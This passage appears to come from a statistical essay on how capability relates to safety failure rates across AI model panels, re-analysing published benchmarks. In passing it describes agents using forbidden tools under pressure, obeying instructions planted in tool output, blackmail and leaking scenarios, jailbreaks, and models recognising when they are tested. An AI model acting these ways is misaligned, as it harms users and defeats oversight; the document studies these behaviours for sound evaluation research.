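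On average, the variance of the measured failure rates across a panel is the variance of the true rates plus the average of p(1 − p)/k, where p is a model's true rate and k is the number of prompts per model. This added noise reduces the share of the variance that a curve can explain. If the nine-model example gives the true failure rates, noise would make up less than 3 per cent of the total variance with 100 prompts per model and 12 per cent with 20.

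Sampling error matters far more when failures are rare. If every failure rate in the example were divided by ten, so that they ran from 1 to 9 per cent, sampling error with 100 prompts per model would make up 41 per cent of the variance in the measured rates. The models with true rates of 8 and 9 per cent would come out in the wrong order about four times in ten. A parabola that explained 91 per cent of the variance in the true rates would explain only about 54 per cent in the measured ones. That is close to the noise level of Zhang's parabola, at which the quadratic test had a power of only about 0.55 with ten points. With 1,000 prompts per model, sampling error would fall to 7 per cent of the variance.

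Xi is especially sensitive to errors in the order of neighbouring models. Rare failures also produce ties, since several models may have no recorded failures.

Sampling error was minor in the tests that Wang and colleagues examined. But the number of prompts can overstate how much information a benchmark contains. If it consists of groups of m similar prompts, and the results within a group have a correlation of q, the effective number of prompts is

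k / [1 + (m − 1)q]

If 100 prompts fall into ten groups of ten, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 18 independent prompts. Adding prompts also can't correct a systematic error, such as an automated judge that counts cautious answers as unsafe.

### Models from one developer are not independent

All the power figures so far assume that each model provides independent evidence, but models from the same developer are only partly independent. Some panels even include thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model.

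Suppose a panel of ten consists of five unrelated models, each in two versions with the same capability and the same failure rate. The failure rates of the five models will rise in perfect order with capability by chance one time in 120. A permutation test that shuffles all ten versions freely would give that probability as one in 113,400.

The same problem can produce a convincing rise and fall. Suppose three developers have three models each, and the developers sit at the weak end, middle and strong end of the capability scale. If each developer's safety training determines its models' failure rates, the middle developer has the highest rates one time in three by chance. If the nine models were independent, the middle developer's three models would have the three highest rates only one time in 84. A test that assumes independence would therefore find strong evidence for a rise and fall,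 even though there are effectively only three data points.

Usually the dependence is only partial. For developers with m models each, a standard approximation multiplies the variance of r by

1 + (m − 1) × q_C × q_F

Here q_C is the correlation between the capability scores of two models from the same developer, and q_F is the correlation between their failure rates. For twenty models from four developers, with both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 2. The twenty models then provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and an ordinary 5 per cent test of r gives false alarms roughly 17 per cent of the time.

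An evaluator can instead shuffle failure rates only among models from the same developer. Four developers with five models each still allow 207 million orders, so small p-values remain possible. But this tests only whether failure rates vary with capability within a developer's range. It cannot detect a rise and fall that exists only because different developers occupy different parts of the capability scale. The evaluator could also keep each developer's models together and shuffle whole developers, but four developers have only 24 orders, so the p-value could never be lower than 0.042.

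Adding developers is therefore more useful than adding versions of models already in the panel. With the same correlations of 0.5, twenty models from ten developers would be equivalent to about sixteen independent models instead of ten.

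## What do published near-zero correlations between capability and safety hide?

The near-zero correlations in the evaluations below more often hide opposite trends among different developers' models, or scoring rules that count broken output as safe behaviour, than a rise and then fall in safety as capability increases. The evaluations give no good evidence of such a rise and fall. Most of them also test too few models to rule out a substantial relationship.

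### Twelve models and "largely decoupled"

The correlation of about 0.10 in PropensityBench comes from twelve models. Each model acts as an agent with two tools that could finish its task. Its instructions forbid one of them and explain the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages to finish the task. The failure rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at least once. It ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The capability score is the model's Arena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous replies.

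With twelve models, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an r of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. Even the sign is unclear, because the caption of the scatter plot describes a weak positive correlation between rating and failure rate, while the main text describes one between rating and safety, which would be the opposite result.

The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak model can call it. In terms of ability times willingness, ability is close to 1 for every model and only willingness varies. This design makes a hump caused by rising ability and falling willingness unlikely, so a hump would need some other cause.

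Differences between developers are easier to see. They account for 71 per cent of the variance in the twelve failure rates, compared with the 36 per cent expected if the five developers' names were shuffled among the models. Google's three models failed in 68 to 79 per cent of scenarios and OpenAI's four in 10.5 to 46 per cent. The larger Llama 3.1 model was safer than the smaller one, failing in 55.4 against 66.5 per cent of scenarios, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was less safe than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0 against 68.0 per cent).

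The ranking also depends on the pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 3.7 per cent of scenarios without urgent messages, the third-lowest rate, but in 77.8 per cent under full pressure, the second-highest. A correlation calculated under one condition may therefore not hold under the other.

Sehwag and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model safer. A single highly rated model with a 79 per cent failure rate is enough to support that. But twelve models can't establish that capability and safety are "largely decoupled", because that claim is about the whole relationship.

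### What a low correlation with capability does and doesn't show

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) sorted safety benchmarks by their rank correlation with capability. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models in their main analysis, this score captured 71 per cent of the variation. They then calculated Spearman's rho between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

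| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference between replies | +0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
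| WMDP, chemical | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 |

The high correlations are informative. A developer can expect to raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a more capable model, so a higher score is poor evidence of separate safety work. The low correlations are harder to interpret. The paper's introduction warns that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect on a benchmark's quality. This is right, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. But the methods section takes a low correlation as a sign that the benchmark measures something distinct from general capability, which doesn't follow, as the nine-model example shows.

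A rank correlation is close to the right tool for testing whether greater capability alone raises a safety score, but the result applies only to the models in the panel. If failures rise with capability until the middle of the panel and then fall, the correlation can be near zero, and the benchmark passes as separate from capability. Yet a developer whose models are past the peak can improve its score through capability alone, which is the problem the test was meant to catch. The 2024 panel included models as small as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B were among its strongest, so its results have little bearing on the much more capable models of 2026.

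Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is under 0.40. They chose this cut-off after finding that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. With 26 models, the standard error of a rho near zero is 0.20, so the cut-off can't reliably separate benchmarks close to it, such as Discrim-Eval (0.33) and AdvGLUE++, a test of altered text (0.46). The paper also describes the sycophancy correlation as low, although at −0.67 it is slightly stronger than the one for Chatbot Arena. That label makes sense for safetywashing, because greater capability would lower the sycophancy score, but it would be misleading as a statement about dependence.

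Ren and colleagues argue that an agreement to compare safety methods only on the same model may not solve the problem, because such norms tend to erode. Early work on image recognition, for example, used robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. The TruthfulQA result holds for base models as well as chat models, with a correlation of 0.70 among 27 base models. One might expect it to apply only to chat models, since base models may simply repeat falsehoods from their training data.

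### The scoring rule can create or remove a correlation

In Ren and colleagues' results on calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation with accuracy depended heavily on the choice of score. It was 0.96 for the Brier score, a common measure, and 0.20 for root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, while root-mean-square calibration error uses only the calibration term. Neither correlation is wrong, and both came from the same kind of test.

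Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.76 with general knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly, had a correlation of only +0.16. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have a specificity of zero but an F1 of 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results.

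Unusable output is a more serious problem, because weak models produce more of it. InjecAgent plants malicious instructions in the text that an agent's tools return and records whether the agent follows them. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output in 39 per cent of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in all of them. Wang and colleagues publish each model's score under three methods of handling unusable output. Each method gives a different correlation between these scores and the same models' published results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

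| Unusable output counts as | Safety score of Llama-3.1-8B (%) | ρ with GPQA, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 12.3 | +0.56 |
| Missing | 31.9 | +0.30 |
| Safe | 73.7 | +0.23 |

With eighteen models, rho has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so only the first rule gives a significant result. A plain failure rate follows the last rule, because it counts an attack that produces gibberish as a failed attack. An evaluator who used it would report a weak correlation, partly because the weakest models' gibberish was scored as safe.

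The same thing happens on a larger scale in a multilingual test. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models built for particular countries several hundred local jailbreak prompts each, such as a request for help with a rental-deposit fraud specific to South Korea. They separated refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies.

| Model size (parameters) | Models | Attack succeeded (%) | Irrelevant or incoherent (%) | Refused (%) |
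|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 12 | 60.5 | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| 10–50 billion | 7 | 64.6 | 22.3 | 13.1 |
| Over 50 billion | 8 | 63.5 | 12.3 | 24.2 |

Attack success hardly varied with model size because the largest models refused more often but also produced fewer incoherent replies, and these two changes nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who saw only the attack success rates might conclude that size makes no difference. At the extremes, CroissantLLM, with 1.3 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of only 8 per cent, but 63 per cent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Sarvam-105B had an attack success rate of 35 per cent and refused in nearly all the remaining cases.

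These averages compare models tested in different languages, so they show the effect of size only roughly. A further 22 per cent of CroissantLLM's responses are missing, mostly because the prompts were too long for it. The pattern is still what we would expect from multiplying ability by willingness if both grew with size.

### Correlations that shrink as the panel grows

In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, the rank correlation between capability and safe behaviour went from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. Wang and colleagues first added six models, which had a correlation of +0.54 among themselves, and then thirteen more, which had a correlation of +0.01. Before adding the thirteen, they predicted that the pooled correlation would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its 95 per cent interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but the interval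 ran from −0.54 to +0.22 and so included −0.44.

The original interval was even wider, from −0.85 to +0.09. The smaller panel therefore did not establish that more capable models behaved worse in these scenarios, and the larger panel does not establish that capability is irrelevant.

A correlation between two safety benchmarks vanished when the panel grew from seven models to eighteen, but the larger panel's estimate of +0.02 is similarly uncertain. Its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.46 to +0.49, which is good evidence against a strong trade-off but is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

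### Eighteen agents, ordered by capability

Wang and colleagues' published scores can also be checked directly for a curve. The safety score comes from AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. It is one minus the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The capability score is again GPQA, as reported by the models' developers. The analysis below is not in the paper and is exploratory, since some of the patterns became apparent only after the models were sorted by capability.

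| Weaker nine (GPQA, %) | Safety | Stronger nine (GPQA, %) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (28.0) | 0.35 | Qwen-2.5-72B (49.1) | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (30.4) | 0.89 | Llama-3.3-70B (50.0) | 0.39 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (33.2) | 0.24 | GPT-4.1-nano (50.3) | 0.42 |
| Claude-3-Haiku (33.3) | 0.81 | GPT-4o (53.6) | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini (40.2) | 0.31 | DeepSeek-V3 (59.1) | 0.61 |
| Nova-Lite (42.0) | 0.76 | GPT-4.1-mini (65.0) | 0.51 |
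| Mistral-Large (44.0) | 0.24 | GPT-4.1 (66.3) | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (46.7) | 0.78 | Gemini-2.5-Flash (68.3) | 0.62 |
| Nova-Pro (46.9) | 0.75 | o3-mini (77.2) | 0.77 |

Across all eighteen models, r is +0.16 and rho is +0.11. Chatterjee's xi is −0.16, about 1.2 standard deviations below zero, and the best-fitting parabola explains 6 per cent of the variance (p = 0.62). None of these results is evidence of a rise and fall.

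The spread, however, differs between the two halves of the table. The averages are almost equal, at 0.57 for the weaker nine and 0.55 for the stronger nine, but the standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.12. An F-test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it is unreliable when scores don't follow a bell curve, and those of the weaker nine fall into two clusters. The Brown–Forsythe test, which compares typical distances from the median and is more reliable for such data, gives 0.09. The evidence for a real change in spread is therefore weak, and it is weaker still because the comparison was not planned.

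The difference in spread also explains why xi is negative. Among the weaker nine models, safety ranks jump by an average of 12.4 places from one model to the next, about twice the 6.3 expected by chance. Among the stronger nine, they jump by an average of 2.6. Xi adds up all the jumps, so the large ones among the weaker models hide the orderly pattern among the stronger ones.

Differences between developers explain much of this. Three of the four unsafe models in the weaker half are Mistral's, while the five safe ones come from Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. In the stronger half, five of the nine models are OpenAI's.

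The pattern is clearer when the models are grouped by developer. Among OpenAI's six models, safety rises with every increase in GPQA score, from 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.77 for o3-mini. A perfect ordering of six models, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 360. Meta's three models go the opposite way, from 0.89 to 0.78 to 0.39. Mistral's three and Amazon's two also get less safe, or no safer, as capability rises, although groups this small often line up by chance.

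Wang and colleagues' other tests give some support for opposite trends. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios, capability and safety were positively correlated among OpenAI's models and negatively correlated among Meta's. Jailbreak prompts showed the same pattern, with correlations of +0.64 for OpenAI and −0.40 for Meta. Because these tests used partly different models and scoring methods, OpenAI's trend is less likely to be a coincidence. Meta's trend remains uncertain because each test included only three or four of its models.

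Meta's trend may reflect how well its models could carry out harmful tasks. The three Llama models gave usable output in 39, 69 and 84 per cent of InjecAgent cases, rising with capability. The weakest may have scored 0.89 on AgentHarm largely because it couldn't use the tools. OpenAI's more capable models were safer even though they were presumably better able to complete harmful tasks, so a greater willingness to refuse is a more natural explanation for their trend. Meta's models would then be on the rising side of the failure curve and OpenAI's on the falling side. Differences in the two companies' safety training could also produce this pattern.

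The result for the whole panel is fragile too. Without Mistral's three models, xi goes from −0.16 to +0.29, and a parabola explains 36 per cent of the variance (p = 0.07), with failures highest at a GPQA score of about 56. This rise and fall appears only after dropping one of the eight developers, a choice made after seeing the data, and it isn't significant even then. A fair test would need new models.

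### One hundred points from ten models

Choi and colleagues also tested ten leading models in ten languages. For each of the 100 combinations, they recorded the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions in that language and the success rate of jailbreak prompts. The correlation was −0.47, so attacks tended to succeed less often where accuracy was higher. After they removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03.

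For each score, the adjustment is

adjusted score = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

This is the same double-centring that distance correlation applies to distances. It removes anything that makes a model safer in every language, or a language riskier for every model. The remaining correlation only tests whether a model is more vulnerable in languages where it performs unusually badly compared with its usual performance. At −0.03, it shows no sign of a straight-line relationship.

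The adjusted correlation is weak evidence about whether more capable models are safer. Average attack success ranged from 2.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 per cent for Mistral Large 3. A calculation from the published table attributes about 90 per cent of the variation to differences between models and another 4 per cent to differences between languages. The adjustment removes both, so the correlation concerns only the remaining 6 per cent. If attack success rose and then fell with capability across the ten models, nearly all of that pattern would be in the model averages, and the adjustment would remove it.

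The 100 points behind the unadjusted −0.47 are not independent, because a model that resists attacks in one language usually resists them in the others. With only ten independent points, the 95 per cent interval would run from −0.85 to +0.23.

The language averages don't add much evidence either. Across the ten languages, the correlation between average accuracy and average attack success is −0.43. Without English, which had the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success, it is −0.05. The benchmark uses one country for each language, so even the English result could reflect the American prompts rather than the language.

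The adjustment lowered the correlation between accuracy and cultural sensitivity, such as noticing that a planned gift would cause offence, from +0.84 to +0.23, so it doesn't force every correlation to zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that general language ability alone doesn't explain the differences in safety, which is a reasonable reading of both results.

### Mutual information alongside rho

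Correlation can miss a curved relationship, so some researchers also report a general measure of dependence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) does this with mutual information. It studies whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, and its data points are prompts, not models, but its results still illustrate how to read the two measures together.

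Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur under independence:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

For continuous scores, mutual information uses an integral instead of a sum, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero only when the scores are independent, so a relationship of any shape makes it positive, but it doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. If the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation r, mutual information equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 0.14 nats.

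Mutual information can detect the rise and fall in the nine-model example. With the three capability groups from the section on maximal correlation, and failure rates split at 50 per cent, it is 0.47 nats. The maximum for that split is 0.69 nats, which it would reach if a model's capability group always determined its side of the cut-off. But shuffled failure rates give an average of 0.16 nats, and the permutation p-value is 0.14, the same as for maximal correlation. Like the other general measures, mutual information tends to be too high in small panels.

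Heidari and colleagues compared two signs that a model recognises a test. The first was a probe's score, which places the model's internal activity on a scale from test-like to typical of ordinary use. The second was a rating from 0 to 3, by another language model, of how clearly the written response showed awareness of being tested. They used six models and 1,000 prompts, with three responses to each prompt.

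Across all models and layers, the largest rank correlation was just under 0.19 in absolute value, and mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats. For jointly normal variables, 0.04 nats corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so the mutual information limit is less strict than it looks.

The ratings also left little to predict, because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses got a 0. For Olmo3-32B, whose ratings varied most, the mutual information between any predictor and the rating of a single response could not exceed about 0.24 nats, and 0.04 would be a sixth of that. For Nemotron3-49B, the limit was about 0.014, so leaving aside estimation error, its mutual information would have been below 0.04 even if the probe had predicted every rating perfectly. The estimation method is also poorly suited to a score that is nearly always 0, because it relies on distances between neighbouring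 points.

Heidari and colleagues also repeated the analysis with random directions in the models' internal activity, a comparison that is more informative than either limit. Mutual information for the real probe was within about 0.006 nats of the random result for all six models. The largest rank correlation was higher than the random one for only two, Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). There was therefore no strong curved relationship behind the near-zero rho that mutual information could detect, although any relationship was hard to find because non-zero ratings were rare.

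In an experiment, however, pushing a model's internal activity towards the test-like end of the probe's scale made its responses show more awareness of being tested. The average rating rose by at most about 0.2 points for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Very strong pushes could make a model's output degenerate, so the effect is clearest at moderate strengths. Under normal conditions, the ratings varied too little for either measure to detect this link.
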